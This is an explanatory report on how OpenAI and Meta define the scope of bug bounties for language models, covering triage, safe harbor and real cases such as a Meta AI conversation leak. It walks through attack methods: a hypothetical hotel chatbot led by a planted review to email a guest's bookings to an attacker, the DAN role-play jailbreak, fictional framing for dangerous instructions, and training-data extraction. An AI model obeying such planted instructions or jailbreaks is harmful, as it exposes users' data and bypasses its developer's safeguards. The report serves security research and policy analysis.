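# How OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have changed the scope of their bug bounties since 2023

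## What the scope of a bug bounty decides

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in its products. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple among the companies that run one. Google alone paid 632 people in 68 countries in 2023. Some look for flaws full-time, and others work at other companies or at universities. The industry calls them all security researchers.

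A bug bounty's scope is the set of rules for which reports it accepts and pays for. For ordinary software, scope is mostly uncontroversial. A flaw that lets a stranger read someone else's messages counts, for example. Scope is harder to set for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a user can often get a chatbot to write something its developer wanted it to refuse without breaking into anything. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have differed on whether to pay for reports like that, and each has revised its rules since 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at first excluded reports about its models' output. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, added language models to a bounty it already ran. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separated its security bounty from a program for invited researchers.

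### From report to payment

A researcher who thinks they have found a flaw writes a report. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, the report should include either a detailed description with steps that someone else can repeat, or a working demonstration. At first, only the company and the people handling the report on its behalf can see it.

The next step is triage, a first review to decide whether the report is in scope and how severe the flaw is. Google's own security engineers judge the quality of the report and the severity and impact of the flaw, then pass real problems to the team that owns the product. Wang and colleagues note that most reports produce no bug for a product team to work on, though a single report can produce several.

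Many companies instead use a platform, and the two most relevant to this report are Bugcrowd and HackerOne. They host companies' bounty rules and receive the reports. Bugcrowd's engineers can also do the first review, in which they remove duplicates and check scope and impact, according to Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023). In Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, "triaged" means that an engineer has confirmed that the report is valid and not a duplicate. The company then accepts or rejects it.

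An accurate report can still earn nothing. Bugcrowd has an "informational" status for flaws that a company can reproduce but does not intend to fix. Its guide for companies lists that status under accepted reports, while *Understanding Substates*, which explains the statuses to researchers, lists it under rejected ones. OpenAI, whose security bounty runs on Bugcrowd, pays nothing for informational findings.

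Severity largely determines how much a bug bounty pays. Bugcrowd's public Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy gives common flaws a priority from P1 (most serious) to P5 (informational). OpenAI uses it for the first rating but can raise or lower the result. Bugcrowd suggests a payment to match the priority, and the company can change the amount. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards by type and severity, and its reviewers then add bonuses or subtract penalties, for example when an attack works only under narrow conditions.

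Bugcrowd tells companies to reward a report once they have accepted it as something to fix, which can be before they fix it. Any public disclosure comes last. Under HackerOne's default setting, either the researcher or the company can ask to publish a closed report, and a report on a fixed flaw becomes public within 30 days if nobody objects. Companies can choose stricter settings that require their approval or prevent publication.

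A company's choice of what to reward affects what researchers look for. In July 2024 Google raised its top rewards by about 200 percent. Over the following six months it received about 13 more bugs a month than before, an increase of roughly 37 percent. Wang and colleagues do not find clear statistical evidence that the raise caused the overall increase, but they find that Google received more high-value bugs. Some of these came from established researchers who had shifted their attention, and some from a small number of very productive newcomers.

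Some companies accept reports of flaws without paying for them. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what to expect in return, but it doesn't promise money. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* describes a bounty as more complex, because the company must also set rewards and response targets. A public bounty is open to anyone who meets its conditions, while an invited program is open only to researchers the company selects. HackerOne imposes strict confidentiality on invited programs by default.

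In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 40 percent ran a bounty and 16 percent had a disclosure policy without rewards. They found no reporting channel for another 36 percent. Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

### Three dimensions of scope

Scope has three dimensions, and a report has to satisfy all of them.

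First, the scope decides which systems the bounty covers. Skroutz, a Greek shopping site in the sample that Piao and colleagues studied, lists its "AI-chatbot agent" as out of scope, so a researcher who reported a serious flaw in that chatbot would have no claim to a reward.

The second thing a bounty's scope decides is which kinds of flaw count. Brave, which makes a web browser, does not treat "AI misuse" as a valid vulnerability, so a report of it may be ineligible even if the product is covered.

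Third, the scope decides what proof of harm the researcher must supply. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for abuse of its agents (AI products that take actions such as browsing on a user's behalf), it required that certain attacks work at least 50 percent of the time. Such an attack would not qualify if it worked only once in ten tries, even if it involved the right product and the right kind of flaw.

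A company can loosen one of these rules without changing the others. It can therefore announce that a new AI product is "in scope" without saying whether it will pay for reports of bad answers from that product.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and two other failures

Most disputes over AI bounties concern the second dimension, and they depend on a few terms that people often confuse. Suppose, for example, that a hotel-booking site has a chatbot called Concierge. Its developer has set it up to refuse requests for dangerous instructions and given it access to hotel reviews, the bookings of the guest using it, and email.

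A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a guest asks Concierge for a short story in which a locksmith teaches an apprentice to open hotel-room doors, and Concierge writes one that contains working instructions. The guest has got around the developer's rule, but has not seen anyone else's booking or affected anyone else's chat.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose an attacker posts a hotel review with an instruction for any chatbot that reads it to email the guest's booking details to an address the attacker controls. Another guest asks Concierge to summarize the reviews, and Concierge sends the email. The guest made an ordinary request, and the attacker never accessed the guest's account. The email is an example of what security researchers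 call data exfiltration, which means moving a user's private data to a place the attacker controls.

The attack works because the developer's instructions and the hotel review both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably determine which to follow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes such systems as "inherently confusable". It advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If Concierge could not send email, the planted review would do much less damage.

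In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (March 2024), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. This is broader than the Concierge example, because the untrusted text can come from the user. For a bounty, though, it matters a great deal whether the attack harms someone other than the attacker.

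Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce material it was trained on. If a guest found a prompt that made Concierge print a stranger's real phone number from its training data, the stranger would be the victim, even if they had never used the site.

A hallucination is false model output presented as fact. For example, Concierge's reply to a guest might list a pool that the hotel doesn't have, even with no attacker involved. Hallucinations complicate triage because an invented secret can look like a leaked one. A researcher who gets Concierge to print an "administrator password" has shown very little until they demonstrate that the password works.

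Piao and colleagues looked at the 48 companies in their sample that mentioned AI flaws and counted how often they placed each kind of flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the model itself) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
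| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they show fairly clearly that companies mostly accept flaws that fit the usual idea of a security breach. HackerOne defines a vulnerability as a software bug that lets an attacker do something a security policy forbids, and the planted hotel review fits that definition much better than the locksmith story does. Microsoft likewise rates prompt injection by its security impact and assesses content problems separately.

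Companies give several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from their bug bounties. Google says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. The first reason is persuasive as far as other users' data is concerned, but much less so when the output could help someone hurt people outside the chat, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Another reason is that a bad answer from a model may have no single cause to remove, whereas an engineer can often fix an ordinary bug by changing some code. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the person doing triage may be unable to reproduce what the researcher saw. Five companies in the sample cited that problem.

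These objections help explain why some companies run two kinds of bounty. A security bounty pays for flaws that give someone access, data or control they are not authorized to have, while a safety bounty pays for ways to make an AI product cause harm, whether or not they count as security vulnerabilities.

A company's written policy also does not always show how it will handle a report. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. If a policy does not mention AI, a researcher cannot assume either that the company will reject a report of an AI flaw or that it will pay for it.

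### Safe harbor

Testing someone else's computer system without permission can break the law, even when the tester means well. Companies therefore often include a safe harbor in their rules, a promise not to take legal action against research that follows the rules.

Meta's *Terms & conditions* authorize testing of the systems listed as in scope, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and promise not to sue researchers who comply. But Meta decides "in its sole discretion" whether someone has complied, whereas HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* recommends that a company not decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta also cannot stop a third party from suing, and in that case it promises only to make known that it had authorized the research.

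A company can legally protect research that its bug bounty doesn't pay for. OpenAI's safe harbor covers research on model behavior (what a model says or does in response to its input) even where its security bounty pays nothing for the result. HackerOne offers companies two safe harbor statements, one for conventional security research and one for AI research, and neither changes a program's scope. It introduced the AI statement only in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Eleven months earlier, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) had reported that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

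### How to date a rule

Companies edit their program pages without notice, so today's page is poor evidence of what the rules were two years ago. A claim about past wording needs a dated copy of the page, a dated company announcement, or a quotation published at the time. Piao and colleagues compared copies in the Internet Archive and the change logs that platforms keep, and used public announcements for two companies whose old pages were missing. They found 205 changes related to AI between 2018 and 2025.

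The date on a stored copy of a bug bounty page shows that the wording existed by then, but not whether it was still in force. Copies of OpenAI's Bugcrowd page dated July 2024 and November 2025 both give a maximum reward of $20,000. But OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), published on March 26, so the November copy probably preserves an older text.

TechTarget quoted OpenAI's exclusion of model safety issues when it reported on the bounty's launch in April 2023, so that wording must be at least as old as the report.

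Changes to Bugcrowd's severity scale can affect how OpenAI rates a report without any edit to OpenAI's own page, because OpenAI takes its first ratings from that scale. Bugcrowd added categories for language models to the scale in December 2023, and its *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* describes them.

The results of a bug bounty are harder to trace than its rules. Invitation-only programs usually require members to keep them confidential, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies. Even in public bounties, a fix may leave little public record. OpenAI (2025) says in its policy on CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, that it will generally assign them to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. A researcher could therefore be rewarded for reporting a serious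 flaw in ChatGPT's servers, and OpenAI could fix it, without the flaw appearing in the catalogue.

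## April 2023: OpenAI pays for security flaws and excludes model behavior

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on April 11, 2023. The month before, a bug in ChatGPT had let some users see other people's conversations, and OpenAI had temporarily shut the service down. The company admitted that the bug might have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of some users' card numbers, according to SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program*. Three days later, a researcher known as rez0 announced on Twitter that he had found more than 80 secret plugins (add-ons) for ChatGPT. Gal Nagli, who had reported a different ChatGPT flaw, replied that he would help OpenAI catch such cases if it ran a paid bounty.

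People who wrote jailbreaks also had some reason to expect a bounty program. In March, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman replied to a post by Alex Albert, a jailbreak enthusiast, and hinted at plans for a bug bounty or a network of red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he wrote. The bounty that OpenAI launched weeks later excluded jailbreaks and paid only for security flaws like the one Nagli found.

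### What OpenAI covered and paid

OpenAI (2023) invited the public to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and put the detailed rules on its Bugcrowd page. *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program* (Paganini, 2023) listed the systems in scope, including ChatGPT, its paid version, and its logins and subscriptions. OpenAI also covered its own plugins, such as Browsing and Code Interpreter, and plugins that researchers created themselves, but not plugins by other people.

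The bounty also covered the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and the secret keys that give access to it. OpenAI also wanted reports of its confidential information leaking through outside services such as Google Workspace, Trello or Salesforce. An internal planning board left public on Trello would presumably count, even though OpenAI doesn't run Trello.

Some exclusions had nothing to do with AI. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* mentioned that the program excluded social engineering (tricking people into giving an attacker access) and attacks that used stolen or leaked credentials.

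OpenAI offered $200 to $6,500 for an individual flaw, and up to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". It did not explain in its announcement what would make a discovery exceptional.

Within about a day of launch, OpenAI had rewarded 14 findings, at an average of $1,287.50, and more than 500 people had signed up. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, reported that most of the rewards were between $200 and $300 and that one was $6,500. The average was therefore much higher than a typical reward. If it covers all 14 findings, OpenAI paid $18,025 in total, more than a third of it for a single finding.

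Bugcrowd's data also showed that about 75 percent of submissions received a decision within three hours, according to SC Media. Neither outlet reported how many submissions OpenAI rejected, so these figures don't show how many people submitted jailbreaks anyway.

Researchers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized its release. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted". She argued that the best researchers refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements for pay that isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about flaws a company chooses not to fix. OpenAI aimed to authorize release within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). That target softens the rule somewhat, but it was not binding, and OpenAI still made the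 decision.

### The "Model Issues" text

OpenAI excluded model behavior under the heading "Model Issues", with the same warning above and below the exclusion: "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* quoted the text at length when the bounty opened, so the launch wording can be compared with later copies.

The main rule is that issues related to "the content of model prompts and responses" are out of scope. OpenAI gave four examples of safety issues it would not reward.

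- **Jailbreaks and "safety bypasses".** OpenAI named DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a different AI model. Users had got GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, to produce slurs and hateful language this way.
- **Offensive output.** OpenAI described this as getting the model to "say bad things to you".
- **Dangerous instructions.** This covers getting the model to explain how to do bad things.
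- **Malicious code.** A researcher earns nothing for getting the model to write it.

In the last three examples, OpenAI used "you" for the person who both requests and receives the output. This resembles Google's argument about the user's own session, though OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

OpenAI then listed three kinds of hallucination, in which the model pretends to do bad things, to reveal secrets, or to be a computer executing code. For example, a user can ask ChatGPT to act as a company's server and then type commands into the chat. ChatGPT may reply with a convincing list of confidential files that don't exist. Someone new to chatbots could easily mistake the list for evidence of a break-in.

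OpenAI did not let people report these issues through Bugcrowd and did not pay for them. It asked people to use a separate feedback form instead, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. For security reports, OpenAI promised a prompt first response, a fix for valid vulnerabilities, and credit to the first person to report a flaw that led to a change. The Model Issues text contained no similar promises for people who used the form.

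### Code that runs in the sandbox

Code Interpreter made it harder to tell a hallucination from a security flaw. The feature lets ChatGPT write Python programs and actually run them in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of OpenAI's systems.

Remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run your own commands on another company's computer, is normally one of the most serious flaws a researcher can report. But Code Interpreter is designed to run users' commands, so OpenAI excludes code that runs inside the sandbox. The exclusion does not cover escapes from the sandbox, and OpenAI tells researchers how to support a claim that they have escaped.

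They must include the output of `uname -a`, a command that prints details of the operating system. OpenAI says that inside the sandbox, this command shows Linux version 4.4.0 and a date in January 2016. It adds that `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, returns "sandbox" there, and that a list of running processes shows no other user.

If a report contains these results, the person triaging it can see immediately that the researcher never left the sandbox. A different result doesn't prove that the researcher got out, because a model can invent the output of a command it never ran, but it gives OpenAI something to check.

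The sandbox rule addresses a confusion described in *Is this a server leakage?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. A user wrote that ChatGPT's first answer was that it could work only within a controlled environment, but a later answer was that it could run some system commands. The user was alarmed, and then found the rule on Bugcrowd.

A person who said they had helped build the feature gave a fuller explanation in a comment on *Jailbreaking GPT-4's Code Interpreter*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that neither the Python interpreter nor the model is supposed to be a security boundary, and that there is nothing private inside. They compared it to renting a virtual machine from Amazon, where customers expect to be able to look around. They also warned that the model is unreliable about its own limits, and said that many of the apparent security measures described in the post were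 unwanted model behavior.

In *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (November 2024), Willison quoted the rule and called it "significantly more useful" than OpenAI's official documentation of Code Interpreter.

OpenAI may have added the sandbox rule after the launch. The rule appears in a copy of OpenAI's page from July 2024 but not in the text that BetaNews quoted, which goes straight from hallucinations to the ban on reporting through Bugcrowd. However, BetaNews could have cut the rule from its quotation.

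### The exception for security impact

OpenAI excludes issues with prompts and responses, but it may pay for one that has "an additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service".

Press reports of the launch differed in whether they included the rule's exception. On April 12, The Verge's *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT* quoted the rule only as far as "will not be rewarded", which made the exclusion look absolute. TechTarget quoted the sentence with its exception. Its report must date from the same week, because it says the launch happened "on Tuesday", which was April 11. BetaNews also included the exception in a long quotation, and ForkLog gave it in translation.

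OpenAI's page almost certainly included the exception from the first day. There is no sign that OpenAI edited the sentence in the first few days, and it is much more likely that The Verge shortened it. A copy of the page saved on April 11 would show whether the exception was there.

For example, a researcher might get ChatGPT to include web code in its answer. A flaw in ChatGPT's website could then run the code in the browser of anyone who opens the conversation, giving the researcher control of that person's account. The code is part of a model response, but it also has an effect beyond the response, which is what "additional" requires.

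The effect must also be "directly verifiable". In the example, OpenAI can repeat the attack and see whether it takes over an account. An untested password in a chat reply would not be enough. Finally, the effect must be on a service the bounty covers. If the mistake were in another company's plugin, the researcher would have no claim under OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI also limits how researchers can gather the proof. They may use only their own accounts, unless OpenAI authorizes otherwise, and must stop testing if a flaw exposes someone else's data. The researcher in the example would therefore create two accounts and attack one from the other.

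The Model Issues text does not further define "directly verifiable" or specify, for instance, how often an attack must work. It also doesn't mention prompt injection. Whether OpenAI would pay for a prompt injection therefore depended on how the company interpreted the exception, and researchers tested that in the following years.

### Why OpenAI excluded model behavior

OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It added that dealing with them often takes substantial research.

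Melissa Bischoping, a security researcher at Tanium, supported the argument. She told SiliconANGLE that harmful output from ChatGPT was "definitely a risk" but had more to do with the model's training than with any specific bug. She added that companies often limit a bounty's scope so they can follow up on every report, and that they may adjust it over time.

The flaw that Nagli reported in March 2023 shows what OpenAI meant by a discrete bug. It allowed web cache deception, an attack that exploits the copies of pages that many websites store to load faster. An attacker gets the website to store a copy of a page containing a victim's private data, then requests the copy. According to Paganini, this flaw could lead to the takeover of a ChatGPT account. Such a flaw lies in one place, the rules for which pages the website stores. Once engineers correct those rules, the attack stops working for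 everyone, and they can test the fix.

DAN is much harder to fix. OpenAI could block one version of the prompt, but users could reword it or ask ChatGPT to play a different character, such as its "evil twin". Training ChatGPT to refuse all role-play would also block harmless uses, such as writing fiction.

Role-play is also only one way to get around a model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites published attacks that rely on persuasion or on languages with little available text. Others remove the safeguards through a company's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further. Defending against one of these attacks does not necessarily help against the others.

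A reward for every jailbreak would be hard to administer. OpenAI would have to decide whether two differently worded prompts were duplicates, and it might pay repeatedly for the same weakness it could not remove.

OpenAI's argument is less convincing as a reason to exclude all harmful output. Suppose OpenAI filtered out weapons instructions on its website but forgot to turn the filter on in its phone app. An engineer might fix that in an afternoon, but a researcher who reported it would earn nothing under the 2023 text, because the report would be about what the model writes and would not involve unauthorized access.

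The exception could also allow a reward for a problem that OpenAI cannot fully fix, such as a prompt injection that makes ChatGPT send a user's private data to an attacker. OpenAI could close the route by which the data left, but nobody knows how to stop models from following planted instructions altogether. The exception depends on the damage an attack does, while OpenAI's stated reason for the exclusion is about how easily it can fix the problem, and these criteria usually, but not always, lead to the same decision.

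The difficulty of a fix also doesn't explain why people should report model problems for free. OpenAI wanted the reports, and it could in principle have paid for unusually useful ones without paying for every variant of DAN. The Verge suggested another reason, that jailbreaks are probably less of a direct problem for OpenAI than traditional security failures. That seems plausible, because a leak of chat histories immediately harms OpenAI's customers, while the harm from a jailbreak depends on what the user does next.

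OpenAI has largely kept this distinction since then. Its policy on CVE numbers also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. Its *Safety Bug Bounty*, opened in 2026, pays for reports of some kinds of harm from AI products but still excludes jailbreaks.

### The 2024 criticism of OpenAI's safe harbor

Researchers who studied jailbreaks also worried about losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors wrote that AI companies' terms of service prohibited many of the techniques that safety researchers use, including jailbreaks, and allowed the companies to suspend accounts or take legal action even when the research was in good faith.

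Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, was responsible for the most suspensions. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Because Midjourney gave no refunds, such suspensions could quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but many researchers were still hesitant to test its models.

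They also saw a legal risk. In its defense against a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, OpenAI had alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

They criticized bug bounties because the accompanying safe harbors protected only traditional security research. A researcher who found a way into other people's chatbot accounts could be protected, while one who got the same chatbot to produce hate speech was not. They also objected that Anthropic, like Meta, kept the sole right to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

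According to the co-authors, this uncertainty led some researchers to pick less dangerous problems to avoid trouble, and some to share their findings only with close contacts. The evidence is fairly thin. It comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, and the co-authors acknowledge that it leaves out people who were deterred from doing the research at all. It can show that these problems occurred but not how common they were.

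They proposed that companies commit to a legal safe harbor for good-faith research into any flaw in an AI system, including output that the company's usage policy prohibits. They also proposed a "technical safe harbor", under which a company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal after a suspension.

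Longpre and colleagues would limit the protection to people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules, for example on reporting flaws and respecting privacy. This was their reply to the objection that people with bad intentions could claim to be researchers. They accepted that others might weigh the risks differently and that the question needed more empirical study. The legal commitment would cover only civil claims, because a company cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

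More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support of a safe harbor, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

OpenAI had already changed its rules by then. Longpre and colleagues report that it widened its safe harbor in late January 2024 in response to an early draft of their paper. The surviving versions of the text are consistent with this. BetaNews's quotation from the launch includes no safe harbor for research on model behavior, while the July 2024 copy of the page promises protection for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". Late January 2024 is the best available date for that promise, but the only source for OpenAI's reason is Longpre and colleagues, who had asked for the change.

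OpenAI probably added a sentence at the same time stating that it may, "in some very limited cases", reward academic research on model safety or on the disclosure of training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This sentence is also missing from BetaNews's quotation, and Longpre and colleagues describe the January change in almost the same words. Researchers submit their papers by email, and OpenAI gives no amounts or criteria. The sentence is slightly at odds with the statement a few lines above it that no model issue will receive a monetary reward.

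Longpre and colleagues judged that OpenAI had come closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies they compared, but they found it unclear which activities it protected. OpenAI's other rules require researchers to discuss vulnerabilities through Bugcrowd and to wait for permission before publishing, but OpenAI does not accept model issues on Bugcrowd. It is therefore unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak through the feedback form also has to wait for permission. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no response. The new sentence also doesn't mention account suspensions, which were the subject of the second commitment they had asked for.

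## 2023 to 2026: Meta adds language models to its existing bounty

In 2023 Meta opened its existing bug bounty to generative AI. The program began in 2011 with Facebook's website, and over the next ten years Meta extended it to its other apps and devices, including Instagram, WhatsApp and the Quest headsets. By 2021 it had received more than 150,000 reports and paid out over $14 million, according to Meta. The company has mostly judged AI flaws as it judges others, by whether they put someone's security or privacy at risk.

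### Earlier extensions to misuse of data

Meta had already paid for some reports that did not describe faulty code. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data that an outside app had collected on millions of Facebook users. Meta responded with a Data Abuse Bounty, which rewards people who report app developers for misusing Facebook data. A report can earn a reward even if the developer received the data through a feature that worked as Meta built it.

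In 2021 Meta extended the program to scraping, the automated copying of data from a website. In *Expanding Our Bug Bounty Program to Address Scraping*, Gurfinkel promised rewards for reports about scraping methods "even if the data they target is public". Anyone can open a public Facebook profile, but Meta tries to limit how many profiles one person can collect, so it began to count a way around that limit as a bug. At first, Meta offered these rewards only to high-ranking members of its researcher program.

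Meta also accepted reports of scraped datasets found online if the datasets held personal details of at least 100,000 Facebook users. It paid these rewards to charities the researchers chose, because it did not want to encourage people to scrape data themselves.

Meta was therefore willing to pay for reports of misuse well before it had a chatbot. But these extensions all concerned data about Facebook users, so they set little precedent for paying someone who got a chatbot to write something dangerous.

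### The White House commitments and Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta signed voluntary commitments on AI that leading AI companies had helped the White House draw up. Under the commitment on outside reports of flaws, companies could either set up bounties, contests or prizes for weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviours" or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs".

The second option was much easier for Meta, which already had a bounty. A company that chose it could also keep the commitment without paying for any reports of unsafe output, as long as its bounty covered AI systems in some way.

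That autumn the British government asked AI companies to describe their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. In its answer, dated October 20, Meta (2023) quoted the commitment and listed four ways to report problems with Llama 2, a language model it had released for download that year.

| Problem | Where Meta sent it |
|---|---|
| Issues with the model | Llama's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
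| Risky content from the model | A feedback form on Meta's site for developers |
| Bugs and security concerns | Meta's bug bounty page |
| Forbidden or unlicensed uses of Llama | An email address |

Only one of these channels led to the bounty. Someone who got Llama 2 to write instructions for a weapon would have used the feedback form, for which Meta mentioned no reward. This was similar to OpenAI's April 2023 policy, which excluded the content of model responses from its bounty and sent people to a form instead.

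Meta had a similar arrangement for its chatbots. Users could report harmful responses or images inside the app, and Meta said people would review the reports and it would use the results in training. It also told the British government it had submitted its model to a public test at the DEF CON hacker convention in August, where more than 2,500 hackers examined models from several companies. The test let outsiders look for harmful output, but it was a single event and did not commit Meta to paying for such reports afterwards.

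### "Integral privacy or security issues"

According to Meta (2025), the company made its generative AI features available to researchers through its bounty program in 2023. In 2024 it gave more detail about which reports on its language models were in scope. It welcomed reports that demonstrate "integral privacy or security issues", and gave the example of extracting training data "through tactics like model inversion or extraction attacks".

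Meta does not define "integral". It could mean that the problem must lie in the model itself, or that privacy or security must be central to the report. An offensive answer would probably not qualify under either reading, unless it also revealed something private.

Model inversion means using a model's output to infer information about its training data. Suppose a company trains a model to recognize its employees' faces, and the model outputs a confidence score for each match. An attacker could start with a blurry picture and keep adjusting it to raise the score for a particular employee. The final picture may resemble that person, even though the attacker never saw a photo of them. With a language model, an attacker could similarly compare the probabilities the model assigns to different phone numbers after a person's name.

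An extraction attack is more direct because the model itself outputs the memorized text, as when Concierge gave out a stranger's phone number. Meta's sentence is about getting training data out of the model, so "extraction" there probably does not mean copying the model.

Meta does not specify, in its 2025 post or on its scope page, what proof a report of this kind needs. To repeat the attack, Meta would need at least the prompts and the output. The researcher would also need some reason to believe the text came from the training data, because a model can generate a convincing fake phone number or retrieve a real one through a web search. A match with a real person's number would help, but only Meta can check what it trained the model on, so an outsider usually cannot complete the proof alone.

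The program's privacy rules make collecting evidence even harder. Researchers who accidentally come across another person's data must stop, tell Meta what they saw, and delete the data. Someone who extracts a stranger's phone number from Meta AI therefore cannot collect more numbers to show how serious the problem is. Researchers would be safer looking for their own details, such as an old address they once posted online.

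It is also unclear whether Meta would pay for extracting data that was already public. The scraping rule explicitly covers public data, but Meta does not specify whether the sentence on language models does too. A model that repeats a famous speech presumably isn't a privacy problem, but one that gathers scattered personal details about a private individual might be, even if each detail was on a public website.

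### A service, a set of weights and the software around them

A flaw in "Meta's AI" can be in the Meta AI service, the Llama models or the software that runs them. Where the flaw is affects what a researcher can prove and what Meta can do about it.

Meta runs its chatbot, Meta AI, on its own servers, so if a bug there exposes one user's conversations to another, Meta can fix the code and protect everyone at once.

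People can download Meta's Llama models and run them on their own computers, so a researcher can test one without touching Meta's servers or anyone else's account. But if a model has memorized private data, Meta cannot remove the data from copies that people already have. It can only release a corrected version and ask them to switch.

The software that runs Llama can have the same kinds of flaws as other software. In 2024, Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on Llama, had one. Its components exchanged data in pickle, a Python format that can also carry instructions, so an attacker who could send it a message might have been able to run their own code on the computer. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, which carries only data, and the flaw received a public CVE number, CVE-2024-50050. The number was useful because people ran Llama Stack on their own machines and had to install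 the fix themselves. It does not show whether the person who reported the flaw received a bounty.

Meta's bounty covers at least some of this software. A copy of the program's front page from May 26, 2026, lists "Meta AI" and "Open source" among the products in scope. SecurityWeek (2025) had already listed both as covered. "Open source" probably refers to code such as Llama Stack.

It is less clear whether the bounty covers the Llama weights. The front page does not name them, but the rule on "Meta's large language models" is broad enough to include them. The rule's wording would cover a report that a Llama model reveals private training data, but not a report that it writes insults.

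### Ordinary bugs in AI products

The best-documented Meta AI case involved a flaw in Meta's servers rather than an attack on a model. In December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia of the security company AppSecure was testing a feature that lets Meta AI users edit a prompt to get a new response or image. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) explains that Meta AI gave each edited prompt a number. Hodkasia watched the traffic between his browser and Meta's servers, changed the number, and received another person's prompt and the response to it.

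The servers had not checked whether he was allowed to see them. The numbers were easy to guess, so an attacker could have tried many and collected other people's conversations. AppSecure's *Bug Bounty Research* also attributes the flaw to a missing ownership check.

Hodkasia reported the flaw on December 26, 2024, and Meta fixed it on January 24, 2025. Meta said it had found no evidence of abuse. It paid him $10,000 for the main flaw and another $4,550 for related problems he found in the same investigation, according to AppSecure (2025).

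This is an ordinary authorization bug, and the same mistake on a shopping site could have exposed other customers' orders. Meta could have rewarded it under its old rules without mentioning language models. The bug still mattered a great deal to users, because people tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook.

In June 2025 Malwarebytes reported that people were publishing their Meta AI chats in the app's Discover feed, often without realizing it. Strangers could again read personal conversations, but this time the app was working as Meta had designed it, and Meta insisted that this was not a bug.

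A report from May 2026 also concerned the software around an AI product. *Root RCE and full cloud takeover on a Meta service* (zonduu, 2026) described an attack on a service behind Meta's AI meeting and assistant tools. The researcher gained access to the service with a secret key found in code that the website sent to every visitor's browser. Two more flaws allowed access to files outside the intended folders. The service also loaded pickle data unsafely, much as Llama Stack had, and this let the researcher run commands with full control of the system and obtain credentials for Meta's cloud accounts.

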